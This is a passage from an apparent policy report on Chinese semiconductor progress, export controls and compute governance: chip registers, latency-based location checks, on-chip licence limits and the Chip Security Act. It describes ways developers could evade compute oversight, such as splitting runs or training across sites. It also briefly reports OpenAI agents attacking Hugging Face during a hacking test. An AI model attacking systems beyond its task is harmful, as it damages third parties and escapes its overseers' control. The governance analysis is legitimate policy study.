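The Chinese machines are also much less capable. Tom's Hardware compares the best of them, from the Huawei-linked company Yuliangsheng, to a model that ASML designed in 2008 for 32-nanometre chips. Yuliangsheng would have to redesign its machine to make chips below 10 nanometres.

A team in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, built partly from components of old ASML machines. The prototype could produce EUV light but hadn't made a working chip, according to a Reuters report cited by Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 a Huawei executive confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026).

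The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on how long ASML took to develop its lithography machines. One method matches China's best machine in 2025 with a similar ASML machine, then assumes China will need as many years from there as ASML did. The Shenzhen prototype resembles ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, and TSMC began commercial 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. Adding that interval to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039 for the same step in China. The other method counts from when serious development began in each industry.

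| Large-scale commercial use | Matching machines | Matching industries |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese DUV machines for 7-nanometre chips | 2033 to 2036 | 2032 to 2038 |
| Chinese EUV machines for 5-nanometre chips | 2037 to 2039 | 2038 to 2044 |

These dates don't contradict the Chinese target of 2028, because a prototype can make its first chips many years before a factory can rely on it. But they are based on one company's history. Chinese engineers already know which approaches worked for ASML, can hire people who worked there, and have state funding. AI may also speed up their research. Their suppliers are less experienced, though, and no Chinese chipmaker can match TSMC as a testing partner. Commercial Chinese EUV machines in the early 2030s would be surprising but not impossible.

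The light source alone still needs years of work. In October 2026, Landau Flint displayed a prototype that its staff said was three to five years from series production (*Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии*, 2026). One of the company's smaller sources produces just over 15 watts of EUV light, while commercial machines need hundreds of watts from a source that runs reliably for long periods.

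### Why memory limits Huawei more than logic

Huawei still depends heavily on foreign high-bandwidth memory. The table shows Epoch's median estimate of where it will get memory for its 2026 accelerators.

| Accelerator | Number | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
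| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together, the 1.5 million accelerators have about the same processing performance as 880,000 H100s. This is less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Huawei produced about 800,000 accelerators in 2025, so its output is growing quickly. But only 16% of the 2026 total will have Chinese HBM, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year.

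The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding fast. Epoch cites an estimate that it will start 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. In 2026, Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its accelerators do about 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

By 2028 Epoch expects the memory gap to fall to 11 times, while Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte rises to 9 times:

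11 × 9 ≈ 100

An accelerator industry that relied only on Chinese memory would therefore close half the gap in two years but still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch calculates that even under very optimistic assumptions about the growth of Chinese memory production, Huawei's 2030 output would be 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output. Huawei compares better on memory speed, at about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028, so its chips may be more useful for serving finished models than the comparison of computing power suggests.

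### Design software and accelerator software

There is less public evidence about design software. Chinese companies such as Empyrean sell tools for analogue chips and parts of the digital design process, but designers of the most advanced chips still generally use American software. US restrictions on this software in 2025 lasted only about six weeks, too short to force customers to switch. A longer cutoff would be a better test, because Chinese software companies could work closely with SMIC while American ones fell behind on its newest processes.

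CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, came out in 2018 and is still much harder to use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete the training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. If DeepSeek succeeds in training V5 on Huawei's chips, that would be good evidence that CANN has improved. Denying China access to foreign technology probably helps CANN more than it helps Chinese lithography, because programmers can find and fix faults in weeks, and developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to report those faults and write the missing programs.

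### Can other countries stop depending on Taiwan and Chinese refineries?

The United States and the European Union are trying to move some chipmaking out of Taiwan and the rest of East Asia. A 2022 US law provided about $52.7 billion for domestic manufacturing and research, and the EU wants to double its share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would eventually be in Arizona.

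TSMC's Arizona factories reduce the damage that an earthquake or blockade could do, but they don't give buyers another supplier, since TSMC owns them. They also put more of TSMC's production under direct US legal authority, so they do little for a country worried that the US will cut off its access to chips. A customer who wants independence from TSMC has to help Samsung, Intel or a newcomer reach competitive yields.

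Mineral refining should be easier to move, because governments can change where refineries are. Akimitsu argues that the concentration of minerals is "built rather than geological", since refining is much more concentrated than the deposits.

New refineries are possible, but they may not survive because China can sell more cheaply. A private company may hesitate to build a plant that could lose its customers as soon as Chinese exports resume. Governments have therefore begun to guarantee prices. In July 2025 the US Defense Department took a stake in MP Materials, which runs the California mine that Molycorp once owned, and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet materials for ten years.

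Even a small new refinery could weaken China's leverage considerably. Alcoa plans to recover about 100 tonnes of gallium a year, equal to 11% of world production in 2025, in Western Australia with American and Japanese support. If China's output stayed the same, its share would fall from 99% to about 89%. The formula used earlier, with an elasticity of substitution of 5, would then put the cost increase from losing Chinese supply at about 75%, down from 216%. For this to help, the plant would have to sell to countries that China had cut off, and it could not supply all of them.

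### Do controls hasten self-reliance?

CSIS argues that export controls have made Chinese companies willing to buy from domestic suppliers, which decades of industrial policy had failed to do. The government had spent an estimated $150 billion since 2014 and wanted Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they supplied only about 30%. After the controls, Chinese chipmakers began choosing domestic tools and removing American ones from their production lines.

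In the early 2000s, American officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in computer processors. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* says one result was that China tried harder to build its own chip industry.

Defenders of the controls reply that China had already decided to replace American suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates China's national chip policy to 2014, eight years before the main American controls. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports targeted controls, also points to China's 2015 plans and argues that controls raise China's costs and give the United States time. If China was going to replace American suppliers anyway, selling to it would only have helped it in the meantime.

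The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about the Chinese government and the other about Chinese companies. The government chose self-reliance before the controls, but many companies didn't, as SMEE's lack of orders shows. The controls changed what those companies wanted to buy.

It is harder to say how much the controls sped up the improvement of substitutes, because Chinese toolmakers were already gaining when the main controls began. CSET found that China's share of the dry-etching machine market rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024, while lithography remained a serious constraint. That period includes several years before the main controls. The larger gains that CSIS reports probably came mostly from factories making older kinds of chips.

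Market shares can also exaggerate progress. CSIS cites a forecast that Chinese companies will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. If, for example, Chinese companies' sales stayed at one million chips while foreign companies' sales fell from three million to one million, the Chinese share would rise from 25% to 50%.

Which product is denied probably matters more than whether there are controls at all. A ban on Nvidia's accelerators gives Huawei customers, while a ban on lithography machines and HBM makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. McGuire (2025) told a House committee that controls on chipmaking tools were the most decisive leverage the United States had over Chinese technology. The evidence from lithography supports him so far, since China has progressed fastest in tools that are easier to copy.

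Controls on chipmaking tools need allies to cooperate for many years, which is difficult to maintain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. As its list of restricted goods grew, enforcement weakened and members had more reason to ignore the restrictions, and the Soviet Union still obtained important technologies. China is a much larger customer than the Soviet Union was, so toolmakers in Japan and the Netherlands have more to lose by not selling to it.

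*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, September 2026), another CSIS report, concluded that controls could delay China but not secure lasting American leadership. Wessner also co-wrote the CSIS article on Chinese self-reliance, so his report is not independent support for it. He recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. A ten-year delay in Chinese EUV machines would be very valuable if American companies and their allies used the time to develop something better, but much less valuable if they only kept selling the same machines. CSIS reported in March 2026 that most of the research programme in the 2022 chip law was on hold.

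## Can control of compute enforce safety rules?

Control of compute can already help a government find the largest training runs on its own territory, but it can't yet force a rival to follow a safety rule it rejects. A very large run takes tens of thousands of accelerators, which are hard to hide. But most of the tools for checking what a foreign developer does with its own chips exist only as designs. The United States has also used its chokepoints mainly to deny computing power to China, which gives Chinese developers a reason to switch to chips that outside inspectors can't monitor.

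### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can use compute for visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who has large amounts of computing power and what they are doing with it. A register of chip sales could provide much of this information. The factory would give each accelerator a unique number, and whoever owned the chip would report when it was sold, moved or scrapped. An inspector who found 900 chips in a data centre registered for 1,000 would know to ask about the other 100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023, so only a small number of factories would need to number their chips.

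Allocation means influencing who gets computing power. A government might subsidise chips for medical research, for example, or try to slow the growth of the largest clusters. Cloud providers already decide which customers get their chips, so they are well placed to apply such a policy if they know who those customers are. Under one proposal, they would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

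Enforcement means preventing or stopping a forbidden use. A cloud provider can do this by closing an account, but a developer that owns its chips has no provider to cut it off. Some researchers therefore want to put the controls in the chip, which could report its location, count its calculations or stop working when a licence expires.

### Which of these tools exist?

Ansari reviewed the published research on 20 such mechanisms and rated each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and secret work may be more advanced than what has been published. The table compares some of the ratings with the law in early December 2026.

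| Where | Mechanism | Rating | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Register that follows each chip | Near-term | No general register |
| Cloud provider | Usage records, refusal of service | Deployable now | Mostly left to contracts |
| Cloud provider | Checks on customers and their owners | Near-term | US rule covers foreign data centres with advanced chips |
| Data centre | Physical inspection | Deployable now | An option in a pending US bill |
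| Chip | Location from signal delay | Near-term | An option in the same bill |
| Chip | Counting operations, remote off-switch | Needs research | Proposals only |
| Chip | Approval of each run by several governments | Speculative | Proposals only |

Cloud providers have the most practical experience of monitoring computing use because they already record it for billing. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. The software was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, but the users in the test data weren't trying to hide what they were doing. Ansari found no systematic test against a developer that disguised its training as other work.

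Existing laws rely on developers to report their own computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has to assess the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations if their developers kept the trained parameters private, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

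The November rule on renting chips contains the strongest customer checks now in US law. National Law Review notes that a supplier must even tell the buyer that a later switch to restricted rentals would need permission. But these checks are meant to identify Chinese customers, and they don't cover whether a customer tests its models for danger.

### How a chip could prove where it is

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip must be within

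distance ≤ c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending the message and receiving the answer. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A smuggler could slow the reply but couldn't speed it up. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in another device near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

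The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, could make such checks compulsory for exported accelerators. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". This could be software, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that inspections at predictable times would let an operator hide evidence beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason.

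Chipmakers have reportedly given different answers in public and in private about whether the checks are possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. His claim is plausible, because Nvidia already sells a monitoring tool that can show which country a customer's chips are in. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found that location signals were the cheapest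 of the bill's options. According to MIT Technology Review, they are also the hardest to evade.

By early December the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it and two other bills in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). All three bills serve to deny access to chips or the equipment to make them. The Chip Security Act's location checks could later help to verify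 a shared agreement, but none of the bills would make an AI developer follow a safety rule.

### Could a chip refuse to work?

The Chip Security Act would locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify an operating licence before going online.

Ansari describes a design in which the manufacturer would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across each chip. Every circuit would hold an allowance that shrank as the chip worked, and it would stop an essential part of the chip when the allowance ran out. The owner would then need a new signed licence to continue. Each circuit would use up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Nobody has made such a chip or tested it against an owner who tries to break it open.

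Ansari thinks these controls don't have to be unbreakable. A company will obey if cheating costs more than a licence. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably alter a few chips, but altering tens of thousands one by one would be impractical, and inspectors could look for damage. A secret flaw that a government added at the factory would be more dangerous because it would affect every chip at once.

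Inspectors might instead check the training itself. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data it used. An inspector could then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and check whether each produces the next saved copy. This could show that a declared run was genuine, but researchers haven't yet made the method secure and efficient enough for a frontier model. It also wouldn't reveal a second run on chips that the developer hadn't declared.

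### How many chips does a large training run need?

The number of operations in a training run is

C = N × F × u × t

where N is the number of chips, F is the maximum speed of each, u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and t is the time in seconds. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. A run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, then needs

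N = 10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500 chips

These chips would use about 41 megawatts, not counting cooling, in eight-chip servers that each draw 10.2 kilowatts. A government could find a site using that much power through its grid connection, its building permits or satellite images.

A much smaller cluster could do a tenth as much in a year:

800 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 10²⁵ operations

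Its 100 servers would use only about one megawatt, which wouldn't stand out in an ordinary data centre, so an inspector would need the provider's records to notice it. Developers can also train partly with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, so a run might need only half as many chips as estimated here.

The US limit on rentals to Chinese companies, roughly 750 H100s per data centre, is close to the size of the smaller cluster. A company that stayed within the limit at one site could therefore perform nearly 10²⁵ operations in a year, about the EU threshold, but would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. To reach 10²⁶ in 90 days, it would have to rent the maximum from 43 data centres. BIS would treat data centres that shared the work as linked, but each operator would see only what the company rented from it.

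Customers could avoid a reporting threshold for computing by splitting a large run into smaller ones, as bank customers split large payments to avoid reporting them. Ansari cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, that shows how a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations could look like 58 separate runs of 10²². To catch this, providers in different countries would have to report customers' real owners and total usage to the same authority, and no such authority exists. If the threshold were low enough to catch each piece, the authority would also have to sort through a great many harmless customers.

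### Efficiency gains and training across many sites

A fixed threshold goes out of date for two reasons. According to Ansari, the compute used in frontier training doubles about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest run reaches today would be 1/64 of the largest run three years from now, and many ordinary models would exceed it. Better algorithms also let developers get the same abilities from less compute. If the requirement halved every year, for illustration, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and the 800-chip cluster could then train it.

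Regulators could test models regularly and lower the compute threshold when smaller training runs reach dangerous abilities. They would have to act quickly, and a lower threshold would affect more people. A high threshold still has some value, because the largest runs will often be the first to produce a new ability. This early warning gives governments time to prepare before smaller developers can reproduce the ability.

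Splitting a run across distant sites would weaken control more seriously, because inspectors could no longer look for one huge building. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One of these runs exchanged updates between sites only every 38 minutes. Frontier models are far larger, and Ansari says it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with them. Even if they can, someone would still have to obtain 32,500 chips. A register of chip owners would be more useful than satellite images for detecting a scattered run, provided it covered old chips as well as new ones.

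### What if the danger comes after training?

A developer can improve a finished model by letting it do more calculations for each answer, which doesn't count towards a training threshold. The developer can also train a large model privately and use it to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Adjusting a finished model usually takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, 1% is 10²⁴, which 800 H100s could perform in 37 days.

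An incident in July 2026 shows why training limits aren't enough. A group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. The attack happened when the agents were run, so a limit on their training would have helped only if it had kept OpenAI from making them so capable.

Compute can still provide some control after training. Serving millions of people or running thousands of agents takes a lot of chips, and a cloud provider can see such use and shut it down. It can do much less about a small group that runs a few copies of a downloaded model. Ansari found no comprehensive plan for governing compute after training, which is a serious gap now that developers rely more on compute at that stage.

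### A pause enforced through supply

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" to stop AI training runs anywhere in the world that exceed an agreed number of operations. One of them works for the campaign group PauseAI. Governments would limit the production of advanced chips, record where each one went and require sellers to check their customers. The chips would have built-in limits on how much training they could do, and auditors would look for violations afterwards.

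The plan works somewhat like income tax. A law sets the rate, employers withhold the money in advance, and auditors later look for people who cheated. Similarly, a built-in limit would prevent most forbidden runs, and audits would find some of the rest. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't assume that governments are willing to do this or that the hardware is ready.

Ansari cites estimates that controls on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough new chips to replace old ones would take another four years. If work started in 2026, the controls would therefore be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari expects control over chip supply to weaken by 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one, as Chinese factories improve and developers learn to train across many sites. The later date seems more likely for the factories, given the forecasts that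 China won't have commercial EUV machines until the late 2030s.

A pause before the 2030s would have to rely on inspections, power records and limits on new chips. Inspectors could do this work today if governments let them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, also needs each country's consent and can't turn off a reactor. Accelerators are harder to track than uranium in one respect, because they give off no radiation for border guards to detect.

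Withholding supply would put little immediate pressure on a country that refused to join. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese developers have the equivalent of about 2.4 million H100s for frontier work, not counting chips they rent abroad. That is enough for more than 70 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Many of these chips are being used to serve users, but China could move some of them to training if it thought a run was important enough. Withholding supply can limit how far and how fast Chinese developers go beyond the threshold, but only China's agreement could keep them below it in the next few years.

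### Can the United States slow down alone?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slower AI development in September 2026, partly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors do. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on limits, and the United States would seek coordination with China. At American companies, these evaluators could check much more than a chip could, including how well the company tested its models.

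Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a possible law to limit the speed of AI-driven research. One suggestion was to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and wants to keep export controls on China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed banning AI that is too powerful for people to control.

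Rhodium Group connects the two parts of Amodei's position. If the next stage of AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits and also gives a decisive advantage to whoever reaches it first, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Strict chip controls would then let the United States slow down by holding China back. Anthropic would benefit commercially from those controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

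ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the claim that the United States needs China to slow down. Chinese developers learn from American models, methods and research. ChinaTalk estimates that losing this help would roughly double their six-to-seven-month lag. When American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy and probably slow down too.

The effect depends on the kind of slowdown. If American companies kept new models private for six extra months, Chinese developers would lose six months of fresh material, so the gap might hardly change. But the companies would keep improving the models internally and could still use them to help build their successors, so this kind of delay would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most.

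A limit on training compute would slow the development of the models themselves, but it would reduce the American lead by more. If each doubling of compute is worth up to 3.25 months, as in the earlier rule, halving American training compute would remove at most half of the lead, and cutting it to a quarter could remove all of it. ChinaTalk's argument is therefore convincing for a moderate slowdown but much weaker for a long or severe one, because Chinese developers could eventually overtake a leader that had almost stopped. A moderate American law could start without an agreement with China, but a full pause would need one.

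### Why denial and shared rules conflict

Enforcing a shared safety rule depends on chips that somebody can monitor, and denying a rival those chips encourages it to use others. Under a rule that required a safety test before any run of 10²⁶ operations, a Chinese developer that rented 32,500 chips from an American cloud provider would have to comply, because the provider could see the run and stop it. If the same developer used Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, no foreign company could see or stop the run.

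In Rhodium's weak-growth scenario for 2030, strict enforcement cuts Chinese computing power from 20 to 6 units for every 100 in the United States. Much of the lost computing power would presumably have been in American-owned machines, which the US government could have monitored. The remaining 6 units would be mostly Chinese-made chips and old stock in China. Strict enforcement puts tighter limits on what Chinese developers can build, but it leaves outsiders knowing less about what they are building.

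Even tracking can push buyers away. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chip had a built-in way to be located or shut down. Nvidia said it did not. A Chinese company that expects the US government to track its chips, and perhaps one day disable them, has a strong reason to buy from Huawei even if Huawei's chips are worse.

Washington could reduce the conflict by offering access in return for monitoring. BIS reviews applications to exceed the rental limit case by case, so it could approve a Chinese developer that reported its training runs and let inspectors in. But this would require Washington to give up some of its lead, and Beijing could forbid the developer to accept, as it did with the H200. After the reversals of 2025, the developer would also doubt that the licence would last.

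The United States would also have to accept the same rule. It limits how much compute Chinese companies can rent abroad but places no similar limit on American companies. An American law with speed limits would at least give negotiators a rule they could ask China to match. The export controls might help persuade China to agree if Washington were willing to relax them in exchange. If Washington intends to keep them whatever China does, as Amodei's phrase "holding the line on export controls" suggests, they give China no reason to cooperate on safety.

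### Privacy and the power to switch off

Records of computing use can reveal a company's plans, and a government could misuse them to spy on critics or help a favoured competitor. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from the rules. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exempt nearly every university and ordinary business, and a provider can count chip-hours without reading anyone's files. Privacy becomes harder to protect as the rules become more ambitious. An authority has to collect information about much smaller customers to catch a training run split into 43 pieces, and it needs more than a count of operations to check what a model learned.

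Control over the rules could also help the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why the AI industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive called for slowing it down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that expensive tests and audits would crush new companies. It also questions the independence of evaluators such as the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years.

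A high threshold partly solves this, because a start-up with 800 chips wouldn't have to follow the rules, but it doesn't help a start-up that is about to become a serious competitor. Legislators could address the conflict of interest more directly by making the evaluators answer to a public agency and paying them through it. Governments can also give outsiders computing power. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, describes public programmes in the United States and Europe that share computers among researchers, though he acknowledges that computing power remains a bottleneck for such projects.

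The power to disable chips remotely would create the greatest danger. In June 2026 a single order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users for more than two weeks. If every American accelerator had an off-switch, a similar order could shut down data centres that other countries had bought, along with the hospitals and banks that relied on them. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown. That would make it harder for one country to abuse the switch, but it could also let one country protect a developer that had broken the rules. Nobody has worked out which governments' approval would be required.
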